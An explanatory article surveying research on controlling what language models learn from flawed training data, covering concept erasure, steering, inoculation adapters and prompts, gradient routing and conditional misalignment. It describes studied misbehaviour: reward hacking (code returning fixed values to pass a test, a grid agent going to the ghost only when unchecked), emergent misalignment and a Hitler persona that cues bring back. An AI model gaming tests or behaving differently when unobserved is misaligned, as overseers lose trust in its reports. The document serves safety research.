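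The proof doesn't cover nonlinear readers. Suppose a number inside the network is −2 or 2 for red objects, with equal probability, and 0 for blue ones. Both groups average zero, so LEACE doesn't change the number, and any reader that squares it can tell the colours apart perfectly.

Trained networks contain a lot of such information. In *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, He, Li and colleagues (2026) applied LEACE to face images represented by four vision models, using 85 pairs of attributes such as smiling and high cheekbones. A reader's score was how often it ranked a random face with the erased attribute above a random face without it, so 0.5 is chance. Linear readers scored exactly 0.5 on the images used to fit LEACE. On new images they averaged 0.538 to 0.554, depending on the vision model, while small neural networks averaged 0.863 to 0.903.

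Even a linear model trained on a related task can bring back some of an erased concept's influence. Belrose and colleagues used a method called LEACE to erase gender from a language model's representations of short biographies, from which a linear classifier predicted each person's profession. They measured the typical gap between women and men in how often the classifier recognized their profession. Erasure reduced the gap from 0.198 to 0.084, but retraining the classifier on the erased representations raised it to 0.158. The gap probably grew again because LEACE equalizes the average representations of all women and all men, but not those of women and men within each profession.

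Some methods also aim to stop nonlinear readers from recovering the concept. *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (2025) found that concepts became steadily harder to recover as its method kept fewer dimensions of the representation. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026) proposes a method with guarantees that hold under stated conditions on the whole population. Belrose and colleagues conjecture that no practical method can stop every nonlinear reader without damaging the representation, unless one knows in detail how the data arose. In the worst case, the information could be encrypted. They also left open whether a network trained under linear erasure would learn to encode the concept nonlinearly.

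### Deleting a concept during training

*Concept Ablation Fine-Tuning* (CAFT), which Casademunt and colleagues introduced in 2025, keeps a deletion in place while the model learns. Riché, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Inoculation Adapters*, describe the procedure:

1. The developer fine-tunes the model in the ordinary way and records how its internal vectors change.
2. A statistical method finds the few directions that account for most of the change, or a separate network splits it into features.
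3. A person or another model reads the texts that activate each direction most strongly, and picks out the directions that represent the unwanted concept.
4. The developer fine-tunes the original model again, deleting those directions at several layers.
5. The developer removes the deletion before anyone uses the model.

If the columns of $Q$ are perpendicular unit vectors, the deletion replaces $h$ with $h-QQ^{\top}h$. Backpropagation passes the gradient through the same operation, which removes the part along those vectors, so training gets no signal at that point in the network to strengthen or weaken the concept.

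In the small example, the learned weights (−0.15, 0.2) have no component along the colour direction, so they still give the right outputs when the developer restores the original vectors. This is not guaranteed in a deep network, because restoring the vectors gives later layers inputs unlike those they received in fine-tuning, and the model can again use the concept in the ways it did before fine-tuning.

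### Supplying the concept instead

*Preventative steering*, which Runjin Chen and colleagues introduced in 2025, adds the unwanted direction during fine-tuning and removes it afterwards. According to Riché and colleagues, the developer collects responses to the same questions under opposed instructions, such as to be malicious and not to be malicious. The direction, called the steering vector, is the difference between the model's average internal vectors for the two sets of responses. During fine-tuning, the developer adds a multiple of it to the model's internal vectors at one layer, at every token.

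This reduces learning because training changes a model only to the extent that its outputs differ from the training data. In the earlier example, fine-tuning has to raise the log-odds of a harmful answer from −6 to 4. Without steering, the model's probability of a harmful answer starts about 0.98 below the target, and changes to the weights have to supply the full increase of 10. If the steering vector supplies 8 of that, the starting gap is about 0.10 and the weights supply only 2. When the developer removes the vector, the log-odds drop to −4, a probability of about 2%, compared with 98% if the model had been trained without steering. If the same examples also teach the model to answer in French, training pushes it toward French as strongly as before, because the vector does not make French more likely.

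The calculation assumes that the vector raises the harmful trait and changes nothing else. *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering* (Tang, Murillo and colleagues, 2026) tested the method on sycophancy and hallucination in three models of 7 to 14 billion parameters. Ordinary fine-tuning raised the expression of these traits to between 89% and 100%. At the strongest steering tested, hallucination was still at 70%, 77% and 95% in the three models, and sycophancy ranged from 28% to 76%.

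Steering against hallucination had a much larger effect on how one model responded to harmful requests. The share of these requests that succeeded on a standard test fell from 91% to 6%. Fine-tuning on the hallucination data had apparently weakened the model's refusals, and steering counteracted this. In another model, however, steering against sycophancy raised the success rate from 8% to 12%. General knowledge scores barely moved in either case, so a developer who checked only those would have missed these changes. Each result comes from a single training run.

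### Inoculation adapters

A single vector can represent only a simple trait. Riché and colleagues instead use an *adapter* to supply the unwanted trait. An adapter is a small set of extra weights that a developer can attach to a model or remove. They first train an inoculation adapter on data that show only the unwanted trait. They then freeze it, attach it to the original model, and train a second adapter on the task data, which show both a wanted trait and the unwanted one. Finally, they discard the inoculation adapter and keep the second.

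In most cases, the model's loss at the start of task training was lower with the inoculation adapter attached than in ordinary fine-tuning, as the explanation above predicts. The adapter's effect also depended on which trait it had been trained on. A random frozen adapter of the same size made little difference. An adapter trained on an unrelated trait reduced the unwanted trait somewhat, but also reduced the wanted one.

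They compared the method with others in nine setups covering five model families:

| Model | Wanted trait | Unwanted trait |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Stating confidence levels | Poetic style |
| Llama 3.1 70B | Academic references | Emergent misalignment from medical advice |
| OLMo 2 32B | Technical terms | Emergent misalignment from financial advice |
| Qwen2.5 7B | French | All capitals |
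| Qwen2.5 7B | French | Emergent misalignment from extreme-sports advice |
| Qwen3 32B | Selling products | Emergent misalignment from extreme-sports advice |
| Llama 3.1 70B | French | Writing in a cipher |
| Qwen2.5 7B | All capitals | Hate speech |
| Gemma 2 27B, without chat training | All capitals | Sycophancy |

The four baselines were CAFT, preventative steering, KL regularization and *inoculation prompting*, which supplies the unwanted trait through an instruction. To average over setups, Riché and colleagues scaled each trait from 0 to 1, where 0 is its level before fine-tuning. A score of 1 is the wanted trait's level after training on clean data, or the unwanted trait's level after ordinary training on the mixed data.

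No method did best on both traits. The plain inoculation adapter suppressed the unwanted trait strongly, but the model kept less of the wanted trait than with inoculation prompting or preventative steering. A second version learns how much of the frozen adapter to apply at each token. It kept about as much of the wanted trait as preventative steering and suppressed the unwanted one more. A third version also turns the task adapter down whenever it turns the inoculation adapter up. It kept about as much of the wanted trait as ordinary fine-tuning and suppressed the unwanted one about as much as preventative steering.

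CAFT and KL regularization did worse on average than the best available trade-offs. The KL regularization result follows from the choice of task, because the penalty cannot let French spread to unrelated prompts while keeping harmful advice out. Riché and colleagues tested a variant of CAFT, taking the directions from the inoculation adapter rather than from a model fine-tuned on the task.

The confidence intervals on the averages are too wide to show how large the adapters' advantage is, and results varied widely between setups. For emergent misalignment, the intervals within a setup are probably too narrow, because they were calculated as if the 480 answers to 48 questions were independent. However, Riché and colleagues often reported the best of several versions of a baseline but did not do the same for inoculation adapters, which favours the baselines.

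The cipher setup is the most demanding test of whether a method can separate two traits. The cipher shifts the first letter of each word by 7 places, the second by 8 and so on, so that *chat* becomes *jpjd*. All 50,000 training answers were in French encoded with this cipher, and the model never saw an ordinary French word during fine-tuning. The goal was a model that answers in French but has not learned to write the cipher.

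With ordinary fine-tuning, the model began to learn the cipher, and the quality of its decoded French rose from close to 0 after 5,000 examples to about 0.05 after 15,000 and above 0.20 after 50,000. All three versions of the inoculation adapter produced models that answered in French without reliably learning the cipher. Inoculation prompting did not prevent the model from learning it, because the original model could not write the cipher when instructed to. A developer can, however, train an adapter to write it beforehand.

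The last two setups in the table, like the cipher, involve traits that are hard to produce by instruction. Preventative steering succeeded in two of these three setups. All three kinds of inoculation adapter reduced the unwanted trait in every setup, though they reduced sycophancy only partly. The sycophancy setup needed an extra step because its model had no chat training. An adapter trained directly on sycophantic answers would also have learned to follow instructions, and discarding it would have removed that ability too. Riché and colleagues therefore first trained a temporary adapter for following instructions.

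### Confining what an example can change

An inoculation adapter requires a separate dataset that shows only the unwanted trait. *Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues, 2024) instead uses labels on some of the training data. The developer reserves part of the network for the unwanted behaviour. For each labelled example, the network computes its output as usual, but a mask sets chosen gradients to zero so that the example changes only the reserved part. After training, the developer deletes that part.

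In an experiment on ambiguous goals by Cloud and colleagues, an agent moved around a five-by-five grid containing a diamond and a ghost. They wanted it to go to the diamond, but they could check which one it had reached in only some episodes, and the agent could see in advance which squares they could check. They first trained an agent by ordinary reinforcement learning, penalizing it for reaching the ghost when they could check and otherwise rewarding it for reaching either target. It learned to avoid the ghost when they could check and to go to a nearby ghost when they could not.

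The gradient routing agent had one module for each target. Checked episodes that ended at the diamond updated the diamond module, checked episodes that ended at the ghost updated the ghost module, and unchecked episodes trained the whole network. After training, the agent used only the diamond module. With 5% of squares open to checking, it did about as well as the other methods did with six times as many.

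This works on unlabelled examples because of an effect that Cloud and colleagues call *absorption*. Labelled examples create features in the reserved part that also reduce the error on similar unlabelled examples, which leaves less error for the rest of the network to correct by learning the same thing. In another experiment, they tried to remove a small language model's ability to predict stories that mention forests or trees. When only some of these stories were labelled, gradient routing removed more of the ability than training from scratch without the labelled stories, but it also made the model worse at predicting other stories.

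Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, reduced this damage by switching off the reserved part whenever the model trained on text known to be acceptable. They removed biology from a 254-million-parameter model trained on Wikipedia. For the same performance on other subjects, the model performed worse on biology than one trained without the biology articles, though training took about 6% more computation. Among models of 8 to 64 million parameters, larger models leaked less information from mislabelled examples into the rest of the network.

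*Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026) applies the method to reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score by unintended means. It explains absorption in a similar way to the work on inoculation adapters. If what the reserved part learns from detected hacks also makes undetected hacks likely, the undetected ones cause only small updates elsewhere. The paper also notes that the method can fail to remove hacking. The mask guarantees which parameters a labelled example can change, but an undetected hack that has little in common with the detected ones can still change the part the developer keeps.

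### Concept bottlenecks

A developer can also make the model compute its answer from named concepts. In a *concept bottleneck model*, which Koh and colleagues proposed in 2020, one part of the network predicts a list of concepts from the input, and another part predicts the answer from that list alone. Training requires labels for both the concepts and the answers. If the list contains "square" but no colour, the second part should have no access to colour.

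Colour can still leak through if the concept scores are continuous. Suppose the first part gives red squares a score of 0.95 for "square" and blue squares 0.90. Both scores are nearly correct, but the second part can recover the colour from the difference. Rounding every score to 0 or 1 would remove this signal.

A representation can also hold information it wasn't trained to hold. Cloud and colleagues trained a network to compress and rebuild images of only some handwritten digits, and found that a decoder could rebuild the other digits from its codes too. Assigning part of a code to certain digits would therefore not be enough to keep the others out. Cloud and colleagues then used gradient routing and a penalty on the size of the code to train a network whose code had separate halves for 0–4 and 5–9. A decoder trained to rebuild images from the 5–9 half alone produced nearly the same image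 for every 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4.

Language models need many concepts, and no list includes them all. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, built a concept module into Steerling-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters. They compiled a library of more than 33,000 concepts and used it to label over a trillion tokens of text. The module contains 4% of the model's parameters and sits just before the output. It also has an unnamed part for concepts missing from the library.

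In experiments covering a thousandfold range of computation, the module reduced performance by the same small amount at every scale. Larger models predicted the concepts more accurately and relied on them for more of their output. Steerling-8B came within about 10% of the average benchmark score of similar-sized open models trained with 2 to 16 times as much computation.

By construction, the module's contributions add up to the score the model gives each possible next word. If "red" contributes 1.5 and the unnamed part 0.7, deleting "red" lowers the score by exactly 1.5. However, the remaining 0.7 could still carry information about colour. Madsen and colleagues measure how cleanly the named and unnamed parts separate, and find that the separation improves with scale, but this evidence is weaker than the guarantee about the sum.

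### Concepts without a clean direction

Some concepts do not correspond to one direction. In *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024) added steering vectors to two chat models while the models answered multiple-choice questions from 40 datasets. On several datasets, the vector pushed the model the wrong way for almost half of the questions. Its effect often depended on whether the target answer was labelled A or B, although the researchers had balanced the labels when they computed the vector. Some behaviours hardly changed, possibly because the model represents them nonlinearly or as several separate behaviours.

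These experiments added vectors to finished models, but CAFT and preventative steering rely on similar directions. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) reports that steering is less reliable when the difference vectors for individual examples point in different directions, and when examples with and without the behaviour overlap. A developer can check for both problems in advance. Riché and colleagues found that the standard procedure for preventative steering rejected every pair of responses for the three traits that are hard to produce by instruction, so they had to relax it to get a vector.

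### Concepts nobody named

A developer can remove a concept only after finding a way to identify it, and once one unintended rule is removed, the learner may adopt another. Suppose a learner's prior gives a weight of 90 to a rule about colour, 9 to one about area and 1 to the intended rule about corners, and all three fit the training data. Removing colour reduces the odds against the intended rule from 99:1 to 9:1, but the area rule still outweighs it.

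CAFT can reveal unexpected concepts because it starts from what fine-tuning changed, but someone still has to recognize them. In Riché and colleagues' version, a language model scored each direction against a written description of the unwanted concept, so a concept outside that description would probably have gone unnoticed. For the agents that looked for a yellow line through the green colour grid, a developer who described the unwanted concept as "colour" might not have thought to include a preference for one of the image's three grids.

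### Concepts the intended rule needs

Sometimes the intended rule depends on the concept the developer wants to remove. Belrose and colleagues erased linear information about parts of speech from every layer of several language models. One 13-billion-parameter model's loss rose from 0.66 to 1.84 bits per byte. Deleting the same number of random directions left its loss at 0.66.

The conflict can arise even if the intended rule ignores the concept, as long as the two are correlated in the data. He and colleagues studied the detection of collapsed lungs in 19,237 chest X-rays. Doctors treat the condition with a chest tube, and classifiers are known to use the tube as a shortcut. In these data, 88% of the X-rays with a tube showed a collapsed lung, compared with 11% of those without.

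A score that is $d$ points higher for a collapsed lung and does not depend on the tube still averages about $0.77d$ higher for X-rays with a tube, because more of those patients have a collapsed lung. LEACE forces the averages with and without a tube to be equal, which rules out this score. A linear reader then has to compensate, for example by lowering the score of every X-ray with a tube. After LEACE, linear readers ranked a random X-ray with a collapsed lung above one without it 73% of the time, down from 91%, and treated cases became harder to detect than untreated ones. Small neural networks dropped only from 92% to 90%, because LEACE does not restrict nonlinear readers.

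He and colleagues recovered most of the loss by equalizing the averages separately among patients with and without a collapsed lung. Linear readers then reached 87%, and the tube was about as hard to detect within each group as after ordinary LEACE. Fitting this version requires X-rays that show a tube but no collapsed lung, and the collection had only 170.

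## What changes when training examples come with instructions or explanations?

A developer has to find a concept in a network before deleting it. Describing the concept in words and attaching the description to the training examples is often easier. The model can then either take the description as input or learn to predict it.

### Predicting explanations

Lampinen, Roy and colleagues (2022), in *Tell me why! Explanations support learning relational and causal structure*, trained agents on a problem much like the one about red squares. In each episode, an agent was in a small room with four objects. During training, one object differed from the other three in colour, shape and texture, and the agent earned a reward for walking to it, so any of the three features could identify the right object. At test, one object had a unique colour, another a unique shape and another a unique texture,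 and the fourth had no unique feature.

Some agents also had to predict short explanations that always referred to the same feature, such as "Correct because it is uniquely horizontal-striped". A separate output of the network produced the explanations, and learning to produce them changed the internal representations that the agent also used to choose its moves. The explanations did not affect the reward, and the agents did not need them at test time.

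| Feature | Chosen without explanations | Chosen when explanations named it |
|---|---|---|
| Colour | 55.4% | 95.5% |
| Shape | 24.2% | 87.5% |
| Texture | 15.4% | 86.2% |

These results are averages over three runs. Without explanations, the agents tended to choose by colour, the easiest of the three features for them to learn. Choosing by texture was unusual for them, but explanations about texture made them do so most of the time.

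The agents knew no language when training began, so "striped" meant nothing to them. To predict the word, an agent had to work out the objects' textures and whether one of those textures was unique. Lampinen and colleagues expect that predicting something other than language would also work, provided it picked out the same features. The agents could tell texture from colour, even though the right object was always unique in both, because the two appeared in new combinations from episode to episode.

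In related tasks, random explanations did not help, and neither did giving the agents explanations as input. Learning to reconstruct the whole image was not enough either, although an image contains more information than a sentence.

*Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2023) found the same effect in agents that learned only by imitating an expert's recorded behaviour. It also tested a 70-billion-parameter language model, using a prompt with four worked examples of a similar task in which the relevant feature was always one of two. The model could solve new cases where a third feature mattered, but only if the examples included explanations or written reasoning.

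Training with explanations can also lower accuracy. Zhou and Tan (2021), in *Investigating the Effect of Natural Language Explanations on Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, trained one model to explain whether one sentence follows from another, and a second model to give the answer after reading the sentences and the explanation. Together, the two models did consistently worse than a model trained on the answers alone, on both familiar and new kinds of sentence. Although the generated explanations had the right form, their content was wrong. When the sentences used unfamiliar words, 99% of one model's explanations mentioned people or places that were not in the sentences. Giving the second model correct explanations at test time raised its accuracy sharply. The agents in the rooms avoided this problem because their choices never depended on the text of an explanation.

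### Instructions alongside ambiguous examples

A language model already has some grasp of what "shape" means, so a developer can state which feature matters. Tamkin, Handa and colleagues tested this in *Task Ambiguity in Humans and Language Models* (2022), using sentences such as "The duck is in the canyon". People and models saw two labelled sentences and had to label a third. The first two labels fitted two different rules, such as one based on whether the subject was an animal and another based on whether the place was outdoors.

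When the instruction withheld the relevant feature, people and many of the models scored about 50%. People still got every answer right on one task, detecting a negation, perhaps because negation stands out to them. When the instruction named the feature, people were perfect on five of the six tasks. Two of OpenAI's largest models, which had also been trained on human feedback, came close. Similarly large models without that training did poorly, and so did smaller models with it.

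Tamkin and colleagues also replaced the informative instruction with up to 20 labelled examples, which gradually revealed the rule. They fine-tuned one of the weaker models on 272 ambiguous examples from four of the tasks, and it then matched the best model on the other two tasks. Fine-tuning on similar examples in which only one feature varied did not help. The ambiguous examples seem to have taught the model to use evidence about which rule applied.

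Those models are now several generations old, and current ones routinely follow such instructions. More recent research is about what happens when the training examples come with an instruction that is absent afterwards.

### Inoculation prompting

Suppose a user asks for a function that looks up a customer by name. The answer in the training data pastes the name straight into a database command without any warning to the user. Anyone who types a command in place of a name could then read or delete the whole database. This example contradicts the rule "write safe code unless told otherwise", so training has to move the model away from that rule, and one way to do so is to make the model more willing to harm users in general.

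In inoculation prompting, the developer keeps the request and the flawed answer but adds a system prompt, an instruction that comes before the conversation, such as "The code you write contains a hidden security flaw." An obedient model would give the same flawed answer, so the example now fits the rule "write safe code unless told otherwise", which the model already follows. The developer removes the system prompt after training. An inoculation prompt names the behaviour that the model is not meant to learn, whereas the explanations in the agent experiments named the feature that the agents were meant to use.

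The method probably works for the same reason as preventative steering, with a sentence in place of the steering vector. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that the original model writes unsafe code 1% of the time without the system prompt and 90% of the time with it, and that training continues until the rate on the training prompts is 99%. Without inoculation, training has to raise the log-odds of unsafe code on ordinary requests from −4.6 to 4.6, so the model ends up writing it 99% of the time. With inoculation, training only has to raise the log-odds with the system prompt present, from 2.2 to 4.6. If half of that increase of 2.4 applies to every request and half applies only when the system prompt is present, the log-odds on ordinary requests rise to −3.4, a rate of about 3%.

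Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, first tried the method on harmless traits. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on maths problems with answers in Spanish and in capital letters. When the training prompts included "You always speak in Spanish", the model afterwards answered unrelated questions in English, often in capitals. When the prompts instead included an instruction about capitals, it answered in Spanish and almost never in capitals. The Spanish instruction also weakened the use of capitals in GPT-4.1, though not in the smaller Qwen2.5-7B.

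They then used a single prompt, "You are a malicious, evil assistant", to counter emergent misalignment from three datasets, which contained insecure code, reward hacking, and odd tastes in the arts, such as a liking for out-of-tune recorder solos. The prompt greatly reduced misaligned answers in all three cases. The models still learned the narrow behaviour and showed it without the prompt. For example, the model trained on insecure code still wrote insecure code. The narrow behaviour may have remained because the prompt described the broad trait rather than the narrow one.

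*Inoculation Prompting* (Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues, 2025), a separate paper with the same main title, tested whether a model can still learn something useful from flawed data. In one experiment, every training answer to a programming problem cheated by returning a fixed value that passed the one test in the prompt. For instance, a function for adding up a list might always return 6 because the test list is 1, 2, 3. The inoculation prompts asked for code that passes that test and need not work on anything else. With two of the four prompts, the model solved more problems correctly after training than before. It could still learn Python syntax and how to follow instructions from the cheating answers.

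In another experiment, restaurant reviews in the training data that mentioned ambiance always had a score of 3 or 4, and the rest had 0, 1 or 2. The test data reversed this connection. Stating the connection in the training prompts recovered most of the lost accuracy in the best case. Similar statements about food or shoe size did much worse. In two further experiments, most of the relevant prompts made models less likely to agree with users' wrong answers or to write abusive replies on Reddit.

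If inoculation works by making the bad behaviour likely before training, then instructions that elicit more of it should protect better. Wichers and colleagues found correlations of 0.57 to 0.90 between elicitation and protection in four cases. However, in the experiment with cheating code, none of the instructions made the original model cheat, yet they still worked as inoculation. The researchers think the model had not yet learned to follow instructions. It may have learned to do so during training, which would partly reconcile this result with the explanation.

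Inoculation requires the developer to know about the bad behaviour in advance. Preliminary experiments suggested that its protection weakens with longer training in some settings. Inoculation also made two of the six models more likely to misbehave when asked to. An instruction cannot elicit a trait the model is unable to produce, as the cipher experiment with inoculation adapters showed.

Both of these papers used supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to copy answers from a dataset. In 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues applied inoculation prompting to reinforcement learning in Anthropic's production setting. According to Dubiński and colleagues, MacDiarmid's team reported that it reduced emergent misalignment from reward hacking by 75 to 90%, and that Anthropic had begun using it to train Claude. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) independently reproduced both the misalignment and its reduction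 in an open-source reinforcement learning environment, with four or five runs per setting. Training on synthetic documents did not prevent the misalignment in that environment.

### Misbehaviour that returns with a cue

After inoculation, a model can pass the standard tests and still misbehave in particular contexts. Dubiński and colleagues call this *conditional misalignment*. They also found it with two other common remedies, which are mixing harmful data with harmless data and fine-tuning on harmless data afterwards.

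Models trained on their insecure-code mixtures gave misaligned answers again when asked for a Python string. In another mixing experiment, they wrote fish recipes that each contained a poisonous ingredient, mixed them with ordinary recipes for other dishes, and fine-tuned GPT-4o on the result. The model gave no misaligned answers to the standard questions and did as well as the original model on a test of truthfulness. But it gave some misaligned answers when the questions had a maritime theme, such as how to make a quick buck in the maritime industry.

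They tested later fine-tuning by training GPT-4o on insecure code and then on up to 10,000 helpful and harmless answers. They also re-examined the original experiment's control, in which users asked for insecure code for teaching and the model showed no broad misalignment. Like a fixed inoculation prompt, these requests make the flawed answer appropriate, but their wording varies.

| Training | Model | Misaligned answers to standard questions | Cue | Misaligned answers with the cue |
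|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% poisonous fish recipes | GPT-4o | 0% | A question about boredom on a fishing trip | 8.7% |
| 20% insecure code | GPT-4.1 | At most about 2% | A request for a Python string | 31.2% |
| Insecure code, then 10,000 harmless answers | GPT-4o | Near 0% | A request for a Python string | 0.41% |
| Insecure code for teaching | GPT-4.1 | Near 0% | A mention of preparing for a class | 7.1% |

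Later fine-tuning removed nearly all the misalignment that the tests could find, leaving only about one misaligned answer in 240, mostly on two of the eight questions. The teaching data had a clear effect on GPT-4.1 but hardly any on GPT-4o. Mixing left much more misalignment, and even 5% insecure code was enough for some to return when the cue was present. On some questions, the misalignment rate was highest at an intermediate proportion of harmful data.

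When the cue was present, the misbehaviour was as broad as in ordinary emergent misalignment and extended beyond code and recipes. A developer who doesn't know which training examples were harmful is unlikely to guess the right cue, and testing every possible cue is impractical.

After inoculation, harmless system prompts could still trigger misaligned answers. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on insecure code with the "malicious, evil" prompt in eight separate runs. Prompts such as "You are a maximally truth-seeking AI" then brought back misaligned answers, but had no such effect on the original GPT-4.1 or on a version trained on secure code.

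One training set combined 3,000 ordinary examples with 90 questions whose answers matched Hitler's biography, such as Wagner for a favourite composer. All 90 questions asked for the same unusual answer format. Without inoculation, the trained model gave its name as Hitler 31% of the time when a question asked for that format. The researchers then inoculated ten models with the system prompt "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". When tested without a system prompt, seven of the ten gave the name Hitler in at most 1% of answers. The researchers excluded one run in which inoculation had failed and tried other system prompts on the remaining nine.

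With the inoculation prompt itself, the models gave the name Hitler nearly every time, far more often than without inoculation. The prompt "When roleplaying, be funny!" raised the rate to 90% in some runs and left it at zero in others. Even "Never adopt any unexpected characters" brought the persona back in a substantial share of answers. Broader misalignment rose less, from 6% without a system prompt to 13% with the inoculation prompt.

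The choice of inoculation prompt mattered a lot. In another experiment, the prompt asked for the answer a well-known 20th-century person might have given to a personal question. That prompt suppressed the persona in every run, and only very similar prompts brought it back.

### Meaning or form?

The content of an inoculation prompt matters. Tan and colleagues tested a placebo that closely resembled an effective prompt about code with subtle errors, but did not mention the errors. Neither the placebo nor a meaningless string reduced emergent misalignment. Similarly, in the restaurant experiment, a statement about shoe size was a poor substitute for one about ambiance.

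An instruction's effect seems to depend on the behaviour it produces in the model, which need not follow from the ordinary meaning of the words. Tan and colleagues first trained a model to answer in Spanish whenever the system prompt was "You are Bob." When they then fine-tuned it on Spanish answers in capitals with the same prompt, the prompt inoculated against Spanish about as well as an explicit instruction to speak Spanish. They had also taught the model to answer in capitals as "Alice", but "You are Alice" was a weaker inoculation. Small changes in wording can matter too. Wichers and colleagues found that "Behave as if the above solution is correct" made a model less sycophantic, but replacing "Behave" with "Respond" removed much of the benefit.

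The result depends only partly on how the model initially responds to the prompt. Training also ties some of the new behaviour to the prompt, and the examples do not show which property of the prompt matters, so an instruction meant to resolve one ambiguity introduces another. If every harmful example carries the same sentence, the behaviour could depend on the sentence's meaning, its subject, a few of its words, or the mere presence of a system prompt. The rules "play an odd character when told to" and "play an odd character when the instructions mention characters" would fit the same examples equally well.

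In the made-up example, training added 1.2 to the log-odds on every request and another 1.2 when the system prompt was present. If a harmless system prompt has the property that the second increase depends on, the log-odds are −2.2 and the model writes unsafe code 10% of the time, compared with 3% without a system prompt and 1% before training. The model may have understood the inoculation prompt when training began and still have learned to respond to something other than its meaning.

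Varying the wording may not be enough to prevent this. The requests in the teaching data varied, yet the cue that brought back misalignment in GPT-4.1 included a note that the answer would not intentionally contain errors. A developer could instead add contrasting examples, in which the system prompt forbids odd characters and the model behaves normally. But the developer would then be using training examples to specify what the instruction was supposed to specify, and would need to know which contrasts to include.

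In *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting*, Kwon, Mammeri and colleagues (2026) looked for what the effective cues have in common. They inoculated Qwen2.5 models with 7 and 14 billion parameters against emergent misalignment from five sets of bad advice, then tested them with a range of system prompts. The smaller model gave misaligned answers 1.2% of the time without a system prompt and 48.1% with the inoculation prompt. In a second experiment, they suppressed the use of capitals.

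For each system prompt, they recorded the model's internal vector just before it began to answer and compared it with the average vector for the inoculated training examples. They also used a separate language model to measure how similar each prompt's text was to the inoculation prompt. The table gives the rank correlation between each measure and how often the prompts brought the behaviour back.

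| Suppressed behaviour | Model size | Similarity of internal vectors | Similarity of text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misalignment | 7 billion | 0.89 | 0.67 |
| Misalignment | 14 billion | 0.77 | 0.51 |
| Capitals | 7 billion | 0.90 | −0.24 |
| Capitals | 14 billion | 0.92 | −0.19 |

The negative values for capitals probably arise because some prompts told the model not to use capitals, and so resembled the inoculation prompt, while others asked for something like a public announcement. A prompt can apparently act as a cue even when its wording differs from the inoculation prompt's, if it puts the model into a similar internal state. We should expect some connection, because the model computes its answer from such vectors. Kwon and colleagues also point out that their result is a correlation and does not show that the similarity causes the behaviour. Still, a developer could use the measure to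 decide which prompts to test first.

### Training on a model's own answers

If the inoculation prompt already leads the model to produce something close to the training answers, the model has little left to learn, and little can become tied to the wrong cue. Training on a model's own answers, known as *on-policy* training, should therefore reduce conditional misalignment. To test this, Dubiński and colleagues used a system prompt that told GPT-4.1 and Qwen3-32B to give obviously wrong answers to trivia questions and to be truthful about everything else. They then fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on each model's answers with the same system prompt. They discarded any answer containing a word that began with "a", because otherwise GPT-4.1 would have had almost nothing to learn from its own answers.

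When tested with the inoculation prompt, GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers to the standard questions 11.6% of the time after training on its own answers and 21.6% after training on Qwen's. The version trained on its own answers gave no misaligned answers when tested with a harmless variant of the prompt or with a prompt that described a model giving right answers. On-policy training helped DeepSeek-V3.1 considerably but did not help Qwen3-32B. In both models, conditional misalignment was higher when the model had assigned the training answers lower probability, as the explanation above would predict.

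Including written reasoning in the training answers also helped. Under the inoculation prompt, DeepSeek-V3.1 gave misaligned answers 18.4% of the time after training on Qwen's plain answers, but 3.1% of the time when those answers included Qwen's reasoning. The reasoning may help by giving an innocent explanation for each wrong answer, such as that the user wants one. However, much of the improvement may have come from the format, because removing the reasoning but keeping the empty markers around it still gave a rate of only 6.3%.

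These results help explain why inoculation worked so well for MacDiarmid and colleagues. They used reinforcement learning, which trains a model on its own outputs, and their models wrote out their reasoning. They also tested the models without the inoculation prompt, the condition in which the method looks best. When they instead fine-tuned on finished transcripts with such a prompt added, misalignment remained, especially in tasks where the model acts as an agent.

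Dubiński and colleagues also suggest that inoculation works better against reward hacking because models associate reward hacking less strongly with evil than they do Hitler or insecure code. Under the inoculation prompts, the model with the Hitler persona gave its name as Hitler nearly 100% of the time, while the rate of misaligned answers was up to 31% for insecure code and 11.6% for wrong trivia answers. These rates fit the suggested order, but they are weak evidence because the first measures a different behavior from the other two. Their experiments did not include reinforcement learning, and it remains unclear how much conditional misalignment is left after reinforcement learning with inoculation.

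## Does teaching a model the reasons first change what it learns from examples?

An inoculation prompt accompanies each training example, but a developer can also train a model on documents about how it should behave, and why, before it sees any examples of that behaviour. The documents resemble ordinary text such as news articles, forum threads, textbook chapters and short stories, and the model learns to predict each next word in them, as it did in pretraining. Researchers call this *synthetic document fine-tuning* because another language model writes the documents.

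Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, followed a typical procedure, starting with a several-paragraph description of a world in which some statement was true. A language model listed kinds of documents that might exist in that world, proposed ideas for each kind, wrote the documents, and then criticized and rewrote them. The researchers mixed 40,000 of these documents with an equal number of ordinary web pages, because otherwise the trained model tended to bring up the statement in unrelated conversations.

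Training a model on the documents before the examples changes the prior odds of each rule that is consistent with the examples. Early experiments suggested that this change is very small.

### Descriptions against demonstrations

Meinke and Evans (2023), in *Tell, Don't Show*, fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 on examples in which an assistant refused every question about an injured body part and answered every question about a broken object. The training data also included statements, not written as chats, that the assistant does give advice about certain other body parts. No example mentioned those parts, but the examples suggested that the assistant would refuse questions about them, while the statements suggested that it would answer.

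Over 20 runs, the statements moved the log-odds of giving advice by an average of 0.58 in the stated direction. That multiplies the odds by about 1.8, so a 1% chance of advice becomes 1.8%, though Meinke and Evans give the new chance as 3%. The shift amounts to 0.8 bits of evidence, and overcoming odds of 99 to 1 takes more than 6.6 bits. In a second task, about the gender of teachers in different countries, the shift was 0.31 in a GPT-3 model with 0.4 billion parameters and 0.52 in one with 175 billion, so model size increased the effect only a little. The effect depended on what the statements meant. For instance, statements that mentioned only a country's largest cities also changed the predictions for the country.

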